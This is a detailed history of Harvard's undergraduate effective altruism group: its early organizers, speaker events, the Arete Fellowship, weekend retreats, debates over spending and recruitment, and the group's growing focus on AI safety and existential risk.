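# Harvard's undergraduate effective altruism group: its organizers, programs and move toward AI safety

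## Starting the group and handing it on

Harvard's undergraduate effective altruism group began in about 2012, when a few students met occasionally to talk about how to do good well. Within three years it had a board, a busy speaker program and more applicants than places. Later organizers added an introductory course, and some helped start AI safety programs. Several of them published accounts of what they tried, including their failures.

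Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find and act on the ways of helping others that do the most good. *The Philosophical Core of Effective Altruism* (Berkey, 2020) starts from a definition, endorsed by the philosopher Peter Singer, of EA as both a philosophy and a social movement. Berkey points out that such a movement has to work out which philosophical commitments are essential for its members.

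Most of its work goes to three causes. In global health and poverty, the charity evaluator GiveWell recommends organizations that do a lot of good per dollar. In animal welfare, the main target is factory farming. The third cause is existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, for example from an engineered pandemic or from AI that escapes human control. People who give it top priority are often longtermists, who hold that improving the long-run future is a leading moral priority because most people who will ever live may live then.

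The club has used several names. Ben Kuhn wrote in an October 2013 op-ed, *How Philosophy Made My Life Awesome*, that he was running Harvard High-Impact Philanthropy. By March 2014 the students were signing their event notices "Harvard Effective Altruism", according to the *Effective Altruism* page of the Petrie-Flom Center, which works on health law and bioethics at Harvard Law School. In October 2014 the center's notice *From Harvard College Effective Altruism* used the longer name. The club's own site has since used Harvard Undergraduate Effective Altruism (HUEA), although its page for fall 2025 applicants still had Harvard College Effective Altruism (HCEA). All of these names refer to the same College group. The Harvard University Effective Altruism Student Group was a separate body that coordinated EA groups across Harvard's schools.

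### From one member to a board of ten

In *The New Social Movement of our Generation* (Harvard Political Review, 2015), an organizer wrote that the group was founded in 2012 and remembered occasional meet-ups. Kuhn's account starts slightly earlier. He told an interviewer, Pablo, that in the spring of his first year he went to local meetups of Less Wrong, an online community interested in reasoning. There he met Jeff Kaufman and Julia Wise, two Boston effective altruists, who put him in touch with the students then running Harvard High-Impact Philanthropy. Almost all of those students left after that spring, and Kuhn ended up as president.

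Kuhn was in the class of 2015, so the spring in question should be spring 2012. The two accounts then roughly agree, since 2012 could be either the year the club began or the year Kuhn took over what remained of it. Other students had started the effort before Kuhn, but neither account names them.

In an essay he wrote while president, Kuhn called himself "a comparatively bad leader" who didn't much enjoy the work and did it because he thought it would do a lot of good. He later wrote *Lessons from Running Harvard Effective Altruism*, in which he cautioned that he had only ever run one club. In two years the group grew from one member to a board of ten, with scores more students regularly attending talks.

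Kuhn gave most of the credit to having a second president. When he worked alone, a new idea would get him organizing, then a problem would come up, he would decide the whole thing was doomed, and everything he had started would stop. Toward the end of the first year, John Sturm, who had come to some of the club's events, began organizing too. Sturm took on half the work, often more, and kept going when Kuhn was discouraged. That made Kuhn less afraid of scheduling things, so the club scheduled more. The two hadn't known each other beforehand, and Kuhn advised founders without a partner to start anyway and look for one among the members.

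### Getting students to stop and listen

The club first tried to publicize itself at Harvard's student activities fair. Kuhn brought a Giving Game, in which each passer-by picks one of three charities to receive a dollar. He mostly waited for somebody to glance at the poster, then sheepishly admitted that the idea sounded cheesy. In three hours, he recruited one person who came to more than one meeting.

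Kuhn concluded that the idea did sound crazy and that he had let people see he thought so. He had also worried about wasting their time, but later decided this was silly because students at a fair expect a pitch and can leave whenever they like.

In the revised version, Kuhn walked up to students in a dining hall and held out a dollar bill, which they took without thinking. He then asked whether they wanted to give it to charity. The bill was a prop, and students made the real choice on a computer after three short blurbs. He explained the club only after a student had chosen and asked what this was about. He would admit that the club was unusual but not that it was weird, and he let people go if they weren't interested.

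In *Thoughts on outreach*, Kuhn is more doubtful about pushiness than the dining-hall story suggests. Holding out a dollar got many people onto the mailing list. Few of them did anything more, but he thought that was reasonable for so little effort per person. Pressing his own friends backfired. They came once, or made excuses until he stopped asking, and several became interested later, after he had let the subject drop. Word of mouth also died out, because recruits tended to be less keen than the people who had brought them in.

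In hindsight, he most liked being easy to find. Two of the club's most dedicated members, both of whom joined the board, came from a booth at the extracurriculars fair. That is hard to reconcile with the three wasted hours unless the two members came from a later year's fair. He guessed that the best methods picked out people who already leaned toward EA, and he doubted that boasting about clever members and famous supporters could create interest where there was none.

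### Fifty emails for ten talks

The club nonetheless became known for its famous supporters. More than ten speakers came in a single year, including Singer and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Kuhn hadn't known most of them. He sent cold emails, sometimes with an introduction from a friend or from Nir Eyal, the faculty adviser. He used a tool that returned each message to his inbox if it got no reply within a week, and people often answered his second email.

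About 20% of the people the club cold-emailed gave a talk. At that rate, ten talks would take about fifty emails, not counting reminders. Kuhn found the process demoralizing because most emails didn't lead to a talk, and he began setting himself targets for good emails sent instead of talks booked. He admitted that the Harvard name helped.

The group may also have had other help in bringing Singer to campus in November 2013. Schacter (2013), in *Peter Singer Advocates for Animal Rights*, reported that Singer had already spoken at the Law School that day, in a Petrie-Flom series. The center also co-sponsored the students' event, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *HHIP* (2013) notice, and the economics and philosophy departments supported it. A student group without a supportive research center nearby would probably have less success inviting speakers by email.

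The talk overflowed a 350-seat room. Kuhn thought most of the audience had no interest in anything else the club did, so he saw the benefits as greater credibility and something for the core members to rally around.

The club raised thousands of dollars for speakers' honoraria, and one supporter promised backup funding in case its applications for Harvard grants failed. It didn't need the backup that year, but the promise let Kuhn guarantee speakers their travel costs. Later, Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker financed mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, recommended a much larger sum, $75,000, for Fiona Pollack to organize the EA community at Harvard.

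Much of the remaining work was errands. Kuhn left room bookings late and worried about unanswered emails until he went to the office and found that the pleasant man there had fallen behind. After that, he went in person whenever paperwork was delayed. For a talk by the philosopher Larry Temkin, the organizers filled a whole sandwich board with Temkin's face instead of the usual tiled small posters. A surprising number of people said that was how they had heard of the talk.

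### The philanthropy fellowship

Speakers drew crowds, and the philanthropy fellowship turned some of those attendees into members. (At Harvard, a "fellowship" is usually an unpaid program with an application and required meetings.) The organizers had to line up speakers about a semester ahead, and they found an anonymous donor to match whatever the fellows raised. They then announced the program at every event at the start of the year, put up a short application and advertised it on every mailing list that allowed it. An organizer briefly interviewed promising applicants and explained the schedule and expected attendance.

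Anyone could hear the talks, but only fellows could have dinner with the speakers. The fellows raised money for GiveWell's three top charities in the fall and ran a small experiment in the spring.

The club turned almost nobody away. The application mainly screened out people who wanted to promote their own charity, and Kuhn thought everyone who reached the interview got in. He still believed the application was worthwhile, because people value a group more if it seems hard to join. He also credited the dinners and having students commit early in the semester, before coursework piled up. He called all of this theory, and without a comparison group it's impossible to say which part mattered.

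The club had once looked selective while accepting nearly everyone, but by spring 2015 it really was selective. The Harvard Political Review piece reported 67 applications for 24 places, so at least 43 applicants didn't get in and the acceptance rate was at most about 36%. The piece was a celebratory account by one of the organizers, but its figures are specific. Turning away so many students was a new problem for the club, and Kuhn's reasons for having an application don't obviously justify rejecting most applicants.

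The organizers found it harder to keep fellows than to recruit them. Attendance at the weekly meetings fell substantially in both semesters of Kuhn's program, and after the fall fundraiser the organizers largely lost touch with many of the fellows. Kuhn thought more would have stayed if the group had offered them activities that fit around classes, were plausibly an effective use of a student's time, and looked effective to a casual observer. The organizers had thought of few such activities by the end of the year, and he wished they had started looking sooner.

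In a separate answer to a reader who wanted to start a group, Kuhn also regretted that the club had undervalued socializing, even though fellows kept asking for it on feedback forms. He recalled that before the fellowship existed, the club had held one-off talks and dinner discussions with less prestigious guests. He also recommended a group version of the Giving Game, which had worked well for introducing newcomers to EA. Three organizers each read up on one charity and argued for it, and the students then decided together where to send $50. The club never pressed students to give their own money, for fear of scaring them off.

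Some of the dinners were with other student groups. Sturm learned the most from the one with Harvard College Faith and Action, a Christian group. Many of its members wanted to act as Jesus would, whatever the consequences, and felt that their first duty was to their neighbors. When pressed to choose in a hypothetical, most said that saving one soul outweighed saving any number of lives. Better publicity wouldn't have removed such a fairly deep disagreement with EA.

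### The Giving Game experiment

The fellows' spring project tested the club's own pitch. Students in a Giving Game chose their charity on a computer, so the organizers could randomize which charities and what text each person saw. They measured success by whether the person left an email address at the end.

One version offered three global poverty charities, while the other offered one poverty charity, one charity working on existential risk, and one "meta" charity, roughly one that works through other charities, for instance by raising money for them. People who saw the mixed list were significantly less likely to leave an address. A second comparison suggested that telling people how effective each charity was also put them off, but that result was not statistically significant. The descriptions with this information were also longer, so people may just have got bored.

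Kuhn's summary of the results in *Lessons* gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the effect. The mixed list also changed two charities at once, so the existential-risk charity, the meta charity or the combination may have caused the effect. Giving an email address is also a weak sign of interest, since few people from the games ever came back. Kuhn wrote only that speculative charities "may" reduce engagement, which seems about right. The result is useful for tabling, but it doesn't show whether students would warm to existential risk after an hour's conversation.

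### Early contact with AI risk

The organizers were becoming more interested in AI safety themselves. Tallinn, whom they had hosted under Kuhn, was among the biggest donors to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, an existential-risk organization that started at MIT in 2014. According to a notice that the Petrie-Flom Center passed on, the club seems to have opened that fall semester with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had just made the case for worrying about AI to a wide audience.

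Ales Flidr, who succeeded Kuhn as a co-president, introduced himself on an EA forum as a second-year student. He said his fellow organizers were volunteering for the Future of Life Institute and helping to found groups at MIT and Tufts. Flidr said the institute's work included setting priorities among projects, running conferences and panels for academics and people working in AI, and publicizing existential risk, partly by editing Wikipedia "to replace sci-fi with science". He thought it was all going much faster than expected.

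The College group held Harvard's first Effective Altruism Week from April 12 to 17, 2015. Singer, who was promoting a new book, gave the opening lecture. More than 1,500 people had signed up weeks ahead, so the organizers booked a second lecture hall. Eyal said that this basically never happened at academic events and that students had done it without the administration. The Harvard Crimson reported that Singer criticized a $100 million gift to Lincoln Center in New York, saying the money could have prevented or cured blindness. His model of an altruist was a former student who took a trading job and gave away more than $100,000 after one year.

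The rest of the week included a panel on "earning to give" (taking a well-paid job in order to donate), a talk by the economist Daron Acemoglu on why some countries stay poor, and a competition to win coaching from 80,000 Hours, an organization that advises people on careers that do good. There was also a film screening about existential risk, but AI was at most a minor topic in the program.

AI risk was more prominent in print. In an article for the Harvard Political Review, the organizer put unfriendly AI first in a list of existential risks, while conceding that the public associated the subject with science fiction. To answer doubters, the organizer cited Elon Musk's $10 million donation to the Future of Life Institute and Bill Gates's endorsement of Bostrom's book. Neither fact is evidence that the danger is real. Kuhn had doubted that this kind of name-dropping would win anyone over,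 though it did show ambitious students that the topic had become respectable.

### Who held the job

The leaders of the College group whose names and dates are public are these:

- Ben Kuhn, president from about 2012, then co-president until 2014.
- John Sturm, co-president with Kuhn. John's own introduction, written in his final year, mentions two years of running the group, which probably takes him into the 2014–15 academic year.
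- Ales Flidr, co-president from 2014. The Harvard Crimson (2015) described him as outgoing that December, when Elie Hassenfeld, a GiveWell co-founder and regular guest, spoke to a small audience. Flidr later co-wrote a guide for other organizers.
- Angie Jo, a co-president at the time of Singer's talk in April 2015.
- Marka Ellertson, president in September 2022.
- Nikola Jurkovic, president by March 2023.

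The last two come from Scott and Wall-Feng's *What is Going On With Effective Altruism?*, which also identifies Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist, as faculty adviser. Greene had introduced Singer at the 2015 talk, when Eyal was still the adviser. Harvard Undergraduate Effective Altruism's *Board of Advisors* page lists a second psychologist, Steven Pinker.

That leaves the College group's presidents from 2016 to 2021, and all those after Jurkovic, unidentified. Cullen O'Keefe signed *Harvard EA's 2018–19 Vision* (2018) as president of the university-wide group, not the College one. The College group was still taking applications for its introductory course, the Arete Fellowship, in fall 2025. The course began between 2016 and 2021. Its founder and first known chair was Stephen Casper, a board member who is now an assistant professor at Harvard Kennedy School. According to The Harvard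 Crimson's *Stephen M. Casper* (2020), more than 25 other university groups had adopted it by then.

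## Introducing students to effective altruism: fellowships and retreats

Since fall 2018, the College group has introduced most of its new members to EA through the Arete Fellowship, a short course taught in small discussion sections. By 2022 the organizers were also running regular socials and weekend retreats, and one organizer argued that a single retreat could do more than the whole course.

### The Arete Fellowship

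In fall 2025 the course met in person for two hours on seven Monday evenings. According to Harvard EA, as the club calls itself online, each section had five to eight participants and one or two discussion leaders, who asked questions and let the participants do most of the talking. Participants spent about half of each meeting reading the assigned articles and most of the rest in discussion. Students at any Harvard school could apply, and the organizers aimed the course at people who had never heard of EA or hadn't explored it much.

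Arete grew out of the older philanthropy fellowship, which by spring 2018 had no central organization and no well-kept set of materials. That summer the board put Stephen Casper in charge. He archived the existing materials, renamed the program after a Greek word for excellence and virtue, and wrote a curriculum from scratch. In August 2019, at the end of his year as chair, he posted about the course on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, and offered the materials to any other club.

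Casper's version ran for nine weeks. Each week, fellows read for about an hour on their own, filled out a short form, and then talked for an hour over dinner. The program also included socials, one-to-one talks, a Giving Game and a blog post to write. The weekly reading and discussion totaled about 18 hours, compared with 14 in 2025, when fellows read during the meetings. Busy students tend to skip reading assigned for home, so under the later format more fellows have probably done the reading when the discussion starts.

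Of the 45 fellows in 2018–19, 43 finished, a big improvement on the falling attendance of Kuhn's day. Casper reported that about half were still involved with the club, but that figure included any degree of activity, and some of those fellows had finished only a few months before. An organizer at nearby Tufts later estimated that 2–10% of students who start an introductory EA course engage with EA afterward. Different definitions of "involved" probably explain much of the gap.

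Other clubs found the course easy to copy, and those at MIT, Duke and Stanford were among the first to adopt it. At Brown, Whitaker and a fellow organizer based a semester-long course for credit on Casper's curriculum. They wanted a stronger week on suffering because students in their Arete sections kept asking what consciousness and sentience were.

Fellows in later Harvard cohorts could finish with a capstone project. Many wrote blog posts, while others arranged a talk with a professor or turned key readings into infographics. Some students who had joined online from other universities used theirs to plan a similar course on their own campus. Marka Ellertson, a later president of the club, said the projects let fellows explore an area that interested them and do something besides read what the organizers had picked.

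By fall 2022 the course had been shortened to seven weeks and had around 40 fellows, according to Daniela Shuman, one of its two chairs. Her guess was for one semester, while Casper's 45 covered a whole year, so enrollment had probably almost doubled. At the end, each fellow got a $10 gift card to give to charity, and a second one if they also donated $10 of their own. This was a small change of policy, because Kuhn's club had avoided asking students for their own money.

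### One session

Scott and Wall-Feng, reporting for the Harvard Crimson's magazine, sat in on a section of the spring 2023 course. They attended the second week's session, on global health, which Will Nickols, the other chair, had suggested. Three fellows were there at the start and a fourth came halfway through. The fellows had been assigned two blog posts, a lecture, a TED talk and some charts of life expectancy in different countries. The two leaders went through the vocabulary, asking the group to define each term and react to it.

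One term was "counterfactual impact", the difference between what happens if you do something and what would have happened if you hadn't. The usual example is a soup kitchen with plenty of volunteers. If you stay home, somebody else serves the soup, so your shift makes little difference even though the soup does a lot of good.

The other main terms were for comparing problems:

- Importance is how big the problem is.
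- Tractability is how much good a given amount of effort does.
- Neglectedness is how little other people are already doing about it.

One of the readings expressed this as a product of derivatives. In its usual form, the formula multiplies three ratios:

(good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollars)

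The middle terms cancel, leaving the good done per extra dollar. The last ratio measures neglectedness. An extra $1 million is a 10% increase for a field with $10 million, but only 0.1% for a field with $1 billion. If the other two ratios are the same, the money does a hundred times as much good in the smaller field.

The fellows were unsure of the terms. When a leader asked what "importance" meant, two of them looked at each other, and he suggested working it out from the word. But they asked good questions of their own, such as whether personal interests should affect which problem you work on, and what to do about emergencies that leave no time for calculation. The group didn't settle on an answer to either question.

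Near the end, a leader asked each fellow which of GiveWell's four top charities they would give to. One provided preventive malaria medicine at about $7 per child protected, another provided bed nets at about $5 each, a third supplied vitamin A, and the fourth paid caregivers in Nigeria to get their babies vaccinated.

A donor can't choose between a malaria net and a course of medicine on price alone. The donor also needs to know how many deaths each prevents per dollar, and whether somebody else would have paid for it anyway. One fellow chose the vaccination charity because he thought vaccines would help poor people in more places. Another asked whether introducing vegetables rich in vitamin A would be better than handing out supplements. Neither simply took GiveWell's top pick, and nobody pushed them to. But this was one handpicked hour with four students, in a week about malaria rather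 than AI.

### After the course

The club had no general meeting for students to attend after finishing the course. Shuman said staying involved meant joining one of the side groups, such as the reading group on *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book about existential risk. Nikola Jurkovic, then president, guessed that between 20 and 50 students took part regularly, with dozens more in the introductory programs and hundreds on the mailing lists.

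The side groups didn't match the course very well. Global health and international development were two of the course's five main topics, but when Zazie Huml joined the club, they found no major initiative in either. A couple of people were working on animals, and the club seemed to Huml to be all about longtermism and AI. Huml decided it wasn't for them, but changed their mind when another member pointed out that the club would support them if they started something. They went on to lead its global health programming, including a study of the sources of lead exposure in poorer countries.

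Jurkovic said that the club tried not to favor any problem unfairly, but he guessed that more of its members worked on AI than on anything else. He also pointed out that students interested in animals had their own organization. Huml's experience suggests that a balanced syllabus wasn't enough, because a fellow who liked the malaria week best would have had to create a next step alone, while one already existed for a fellow who preferred the AI week.

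In December 2021, near the end of his first semester, Jurkovic posted a suggestion on the EA Forum for recruiting people who ask new students what they plan to study. He would answer that he was trying to find whatever would let him have the best impact. If the other person said "Oh okay", he could leave it there. If they seemed excited, he would keep going and eventually suggest the introductory course, a reading group or a one-to-one talk.

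He suspected that this would identify more than half of the people who could become highly engaged within months, but he gave no count and warned against relying on it. Like the methods Kuhn liked best, it finds people who already lean toward EA instead of trying to persuade the rest. It also takes almost no extra effort, since students have to introduce themselves anyway. The drawback is that the other person thinks they're making small talk while Jurkovic is deciding whether to pitch to them.

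His checklist for socials is much more detailed. Months ahead, organizers should look for dates to build a theme around, since themed parties seemed to draw perhaps 50% more people. He suggested Petrov Day, which honors a Soviet officer who judged a 1983 missile warning to be a false alarm. A few hours before the party, organizers should message the people they especially want there, typically 8 to 16. They should also walk in as a stranger would and check that the food, the bathroom and the Wi-Fi password are easy to find. Jurkovic added that organizers should only invite people they want to talk to, because it's bad to invite someone personally and then ignore them.

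Kuhn had regretted that the club undervalued socializing, but according to Harvard EA, the 2025–26 program included themed weekly dinners, speakers, weekend retreats, trips to conferences in the US and Europe, and socials that drew people from around ten universities. There was also an eight-week research program for Harvard and MIT students, with mentors and a $1,500 prize for the best project. Its topics were AI governance, technical AI safety, biosecurity, global health and animal welfare, so by then students interested in malaria or animals also had a next step.

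### The case for retreats

In April 2022, Trevor Levin, co-president of the university-wide group, argued in *University Groups Should Do More Retreats* that courses had a basic weakness because students were used to discussing ideas in classrooms without acting on them. He kept meeting people who had basically agreed with EA for a while but carried on with their other plans until a weekend retreat changed their direction. Levin later co-founded the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, an AI safety group, and his forum profile, tlevin, describes a job helping to direct Open Philanthropy's AI governance funding.

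Levin's explanation was that ambitious students choose careers largely by identity. He had thought of himself as a public policy generalist, and needed to feel safe giving that up before he could ask where he would do the most good. A retreat gives people time to reflect, long one-to-one conversations and new friends who have already made such a change. He thought it could achieve in a day or two what might otherwise take months or years. He had also seen retreats clear up misunderstandings that students still had after most or all of an introductory course.

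Levin recommended keeping newcomers to less than half of the group and having everyone stay at least one night, preferably two. He advised holding the retreat early in the semester, when schedules are still flexible, and leaving plenty of time for walks in pairs, ideally somewhere with a view of the horizon. He also advised against having the same person run the sessions and the logistics, because errands such as picking up lunch can conflict with leading a workshop.

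One reader replied that retreats had given him lots of connections but hadn't made him much more motivated or ambitious. He asked how many people changed their plans. Levin guessed, "not with much confidence", that the typical person got slightly more into EA and perhaps 5–10% had a major shift in priorities. His example was someone who arrives thinking EA is a neat way to look at climate policy and leaves alarmed about existential risk. Levin said retreats had twice changed his own plans, once toward organizing EA groups and once from biosecurity toward AI policy or building up EA.

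An organizer at Tufts tried replacing the introductory course with a four-day retreat in Maine. It cost about $9,000 for eight participants and took roughly 1.7 times as much staff time per newcomer as the course. The organizer felt much closer to the group than to any of the usual sections, and more of them stayed involved, but their feedback scores looked about the same. The participants had agreed to give up a long weekend, so they were probably keener to begin with. The organizer remained undecided about which format was better.

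### A weekend at Essex Woods

The Harvard groups held their own retreat in spring 2022. Fifty people registered and about 32 came. Levin estimated that the organizers spent 10 to 12 hours on it, including three or four on finding and dealing with the venue. They saved time by reusing existing workshops and not inviting outside professionals.

Friday was for board games. Saturday had hikes, workshops and walks in pairs, followed by "Hamming circles", in which three to five people spend 20 minutes on each person's problem, and then time in the hot tub and around the fire pit. Sunday ended with a session on careers. Two of Saturday's three afternoon slots included a workshop on AI policy, and no other cause had a workshop. If people left more worried about AI, the choice of workshops may have contributed.

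Scott and Wall-Feng reported that part of an Open Philanthropy grant had paid for a 2022 retreat at Essex Woods, a quiet venue an hour north of campus that charged about $5,000 a night. This was almost certainly the same weekend, since the hot tub, the Hamming circles and the survey question about money all match.

If Levin's guess is right, 5–10% of the 32 people, or about two or three, changed their priorities. Two nights at the reported price would cost $10,000, or roughly $3,000–6,000 for each person who changed, before travel and any other costs.

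Shuman said it would be a good use of money to spend $1,000, or $200 a person, getting five promising people to do AI safety research instead of other AI research. Essex Woods cost at least 15 times as much per convert, though that might still be a bargain if someone goes on to spend a career on a neglected problem.

The estimate also depends on a number that Levin more or less made up on the spot. Nobody had followed the attendees to see who changed plans, or whether the changes lasted. Nobody had compared them with similar students who stayed home either, so it isn't known whether some of the two or three might have changed direction anyway. By the course's own idea of counterfactual impact, if half of them would have, the cost doubles to about $6,000–12,500 per person.

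The organizers ran an anonymous survey, which 18 people answered. On a scale of 1 to 10, they rated their discomfort with the spending at 3.1 on average, and the most common answer was 1. When asked whether the retreat had made them feel more or less like being part of the EA community, they gave an average of 8.3. One person answered 9 to both questions, and Levin agreed that this person might well have read the discomfort scale backward. Changing that discomfort rating to 1 would lower the average to about 2.7.

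Levin pointed out that the sample was biased because everyone in it had accepted a free weekend away. The survey missed anyone who stayed home because of the spending, and about 14 attendees who didn't answer. It's decent evidence that most respondents didn't mind the cost. It can't show whether the retreat changed anyone's career, even if attendees felt closer to the community on the way home.

### Spending, pressure and who applies

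Scott and Wall-Feng compared the cost of the luxurious venue with a figure they attributed to GiveWell, that $10,000 given to a malaria charity could save five lives. Rosenfeld (2022), in *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics*, used a figure of about $5,000 a life, at which $10,000 would save about two. With either figure, the comparison is uncomfortable for a club that teaches students to judge donations this way.

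Rosenfeld thought that most such spending was probably justified, but worried that students who cared about poverty might see the free trips and leave. Rosenfeld also worried that those who stayed would have a reason not to look too hard for flaws in longtermism, since believing it came with flights and dinners. Ellertson, one of the College group's leaders, had raised a similar concern about putting people off. Andrew Garber, who had led Arete sections, suggested that student groups publish rough cost-benefit analyses of their retreats and other big programs.

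Levin compared the spending to what companies pay for recruitment. He said that some problems, above all AI safety, lacked people more than money, and that several people had joined EA because of a retreat. He also thought organizers sometimes took this logic too far. It makes sense not to spend half an hour of a meeting trying to save $10 on food, but people also concluded that saving thousands of dollars wasn't worth a few hours of one person's time. By Levin's standard, if there was a cheaper place than Essex Woods, it would have been worth spending a few more hours to find it.

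Critics also asked who was being recruited. Nickols said applicants to the club's fellowships skewed male, and Shuman was the only woman leading an Arete section. She blamed "a skewed pipeline" from science and philanthropy, and Jurkovic said the technical fields EA drew on had the same problem. Nickols said his groups had been quite diverse and the organizers were working on the imbalance. The club kept no demographic records, so it's hard to tell whether their efforts helped.

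Nickols also had an explanation specific to the club. Word of mouth was its main form of publicity, and men who had taken the course may have mostly told their male friends. That seems plausible, and it suggests a problem with Jurkovic's methods, because pitching to the people you happen to meet and personally inviting the ones you'd enjoy talking to will tend to bring in more people like the current organizers.

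In February 2023, Time magazine published the accounts of seven women who said they had experienced sexual harassment, coercion or assault in EA circles, particularly in the San Francisco Bay Area. Jurkovic said the Harvard organizers were upset by the report and had spent time working out how to be more welcoming to women.

### Levin's change of mind

In August 2023, *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (Banerjee, 2023) gave the harshest account of the methods that Harvard had helped spread. In it, Banerjee explained why he had resigned as president of Columbia's EA group. He had taken the Arete course there and later taught it. Three months after getting involved with EA, he went to a conference and a retreat, where almost everyone told him that AI safety was the most important cause. He came home convinced, and it took him several months to notice that he had never really examined the arguments.

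Banerjee thought retreats make people easier to persuade. Attendees are in an unfamiliar place, don't want to annoy their hosts, and hear confident claims about subjects they know little about. Since the point of the weekend is to talk to everyone, they don't have time to go away and read the opposing arguments. Levin had liked retreats because they got people to act on ideas they had previously only discussed. Banerjee described much the same effect, but on people who hadn't yet checked whether the ideas were right.

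He had a related complaint about the course, which covers charity and animals in the early weeks and existential risk, longtermism and AI in the later ones. Students persuaded by the later weeks stay and become the next leaders, while those who preferred the earlier ones may decide there's no place for them. Over time the club fills with people who agree about AI, even if nobody planned it. This fits what Huml found at Harvard, although Banerjee knew other universities' groups only from talking to their organizers. He also admitted he was probably overestimating the influence of discussion leaders, since the people who became most involved tended to have similar views already.

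Levin had denied in his original post that appealing to people's emotions and friendships amounted to tricking them. He saw a retreat as a chance for people to live by values they already held. The head of university groups at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which advises and funds student groups, told Banerjee in a personal capacity that retreats give people a rare chance to think about big questions. She added that their results vary a lot and that everyone should have other communities to go back to.

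On August 24, less than three weeks after Banerjee's post, Levin withdrew his own. He now saw some merit in Banerjee's criticism. He had also come to believe that student groups should mainly help people learn a lot and get very good at useful things, which would mostly happen through working and talking together on campus. The success of the Harvard AI Safety Team, where he had directed governance programs, helped change his mind. Retreats also cost more than he had realized, and he thought each one should have a definite audience and purpose, such as bringing people who were curious about AI policy, but new to Washington, to meet those who worked there.

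He no longer claimed that retreats, which he now preferred to call "workshops", should be a top priority for every group. He still thought groups should consider them, depending on what they needed and could manage.

Later evidence mostly supports the more modest view. Farestvedt (2024) reviewed 15 retreats around the world in *Insights and Best Practices for CEA Group Support-Funded Retreats*, using surveys, budgets and interviews with organizers and attendees. The main benefit people reported was getting to know other members better. Some changed course, including one who later got a job in AI safety, but new friendships were much more common. Those friendships may still matter, since Farestvedt expected people who felt at home in a group to stay longer and eventually do more. However, attendees generally took the surveys on the last day, so the results have much the same weakness as Harvard's.

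The retreats in the review were also much cheaper. The median university retreat had 15 people and got $2,061 from CEA's fund, about a fifth of what it would cost just to rent Essex Woods for two nights. Farestvedt advised choosing a cheap place and making it cozy, for instance with a few candles.

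## Working with the law school and graduate groups

In 2018, four of Harvard's twelve graduate schools had active EA groups: the law school, the business school, the Kennedy School of Government, and the Graduate School of Arts and Sciences, which includes most master's and PhD students. Baron and Beal, who reviewed EA activity around Boston that year, thought these groups together were possibly the largest collection of EA graduate students in the world. A fifth group, at the school of public health, had gone dormant, and people were trying to revive it.

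Cullen O'Keefe, then a law student, led the university-wide group. Baron and Beal placed the College and graduate groups under it. But O'Keefe wrote in a footnote to his plan for the year, *A Vision for Harvard EA, 2018–19*, that the university-wide group covered every Harvard school except the College. In *I'm Cullen O'Keefe, a Policy Researcher at OpenAI, AMA*, O'Keefe (2020) also described his old job as leading the law school and graduate schools groups. He had contributed to Baron and Beal's review, so he presumably didn't object to their description. Most likely the university-wide group coordinated with the undergraduates without running their club.

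Each semester, more than a dozen graduate students in its Philanthropic Advisory Fellowship, led by Eric Gastfriend, learned about EA while advising large donors on where to give. Clients included Schmidt Futures and the Laura and John Arnold Foundation. Baron and Beal don't report whether any client followed the advice, which matters because one redirected grant could have outweighed everything the students themselves donated.

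The groups had only recently begun working together. Matt Reardon, a law student, led the team that organized EAGxBoston 2018, a one-day EA conference at MIT. It was the first joint project of Harvard's and MIT's groups. By the end of the year, the groups were taking turns hosting a monthly social.

### O'Keefe's plan

O'Keefe inferred from an 80,000 Hours survey of EA organizations that a student group should almost always focus on changing people's careers rather than raising donations. The organizations rated lack of money as a fairly small problem, averaging 1.3 out of 4, and said they would need $250,000 to give up their latest junior hire for three years.

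He wanted to concentrate on "Core EAs", roughly people who give EA considerations at least 80% of the weight in choosing a career. He would use CEA's "funnel" model, in which many people enter at the top and a few end up deeply involved. Organizers would judge an activity by whether it moved someone further down the funnel, and getting a few people all the way through mattered more than getting everyone to the next stage.

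At the top, students would learn a little about EA. O'Keefe wanted to attract people who were already keen to do good, and people from fields that had produced many Core EAs, such as philosophy, computer science, economics and biology. The next step was a one-to-one talk. Signing up was a very light test of reliability, and the talk let the organizer explain ideas with more nuance, suggest reading and perhaps befriend the student.

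O'Keefe admitted that he had no solid model for the stage after that, which was supposed to produce most of the value. He guessed that committed people would mostly teach themselves, and that organizers could help by making introductions, working on career plans and holding social events with some structure.

He also wanted to stop opening the year with a general introduction to EA, since a talk that covered everything would be shallow and still overwhelm newcomers. But introductory talks and activities fairs had worked well at the law school, so he expected to keep them but change their content. Newcomers would hear less about longtermism and more about specific projects that an outsider could appreciate and how widely charities differ in cost-effectiveness.

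That last choice fits poorly with the rest of the plan, which adopted a longtermist framing because CEA had one. O'Keefe didn't want to push other causes aside, and he expected the objection that EA is supposed to be neutral between causes. He answered that neutrality means choosing causes by impartial estimates of how much good they do, which can still lead to favoring one. I think most philosophers would accept that distinction, but the Harvard group was using CEA's estimate rather than making its own. Students would also have heard least about longtermism while deciding whether to join, and Banerjee later disliked something similar about the order of topics in the introductory course.

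### Flidr and Aung's advice

Much of the plan came from Ales Flidr, the College group's former co-president, and James Aung, who had helped lead Oxford's group. Their forum post, *Heuristics from Running Harvard and Oxford EA Groups*, listed tips for their past selves. They warned that most of it rested on anecdotes rather than systematic data.

Their default activity was a one-to-one talk over coffee or on a walk. They could also judge other projects against these talks, since a seven-hour project should be worth at least seven of them. By that standard, the Essex Woods retreat, which later took organizers 10 to 12 hours, had to be worth more than about a dozen talks. That seems achievable with 32 people there, at least if the retreat's financial cost is left out.

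They told organizers to point people to good articles and podcasts instead of teaching EA themselves, because those explain it better than a student can. After a talk, an organizer might send three links chosen for that person. They also said outreach should be an offer that people can take or leave. Aung judged an event by whether someone in the audience would now know if EA interested them. Many of Oxford's speaker events failed that test, as did its fundraising campaign.

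The advice "Don't introduce EA" confused some readers. In the comments, an Oxford organizer explained that it was partly an argument against introductory discussion groups, because organizers can often save time by lending people a book instead. A reading group on technical AI safety papers could also attract computer scientists who had never heard of EA.

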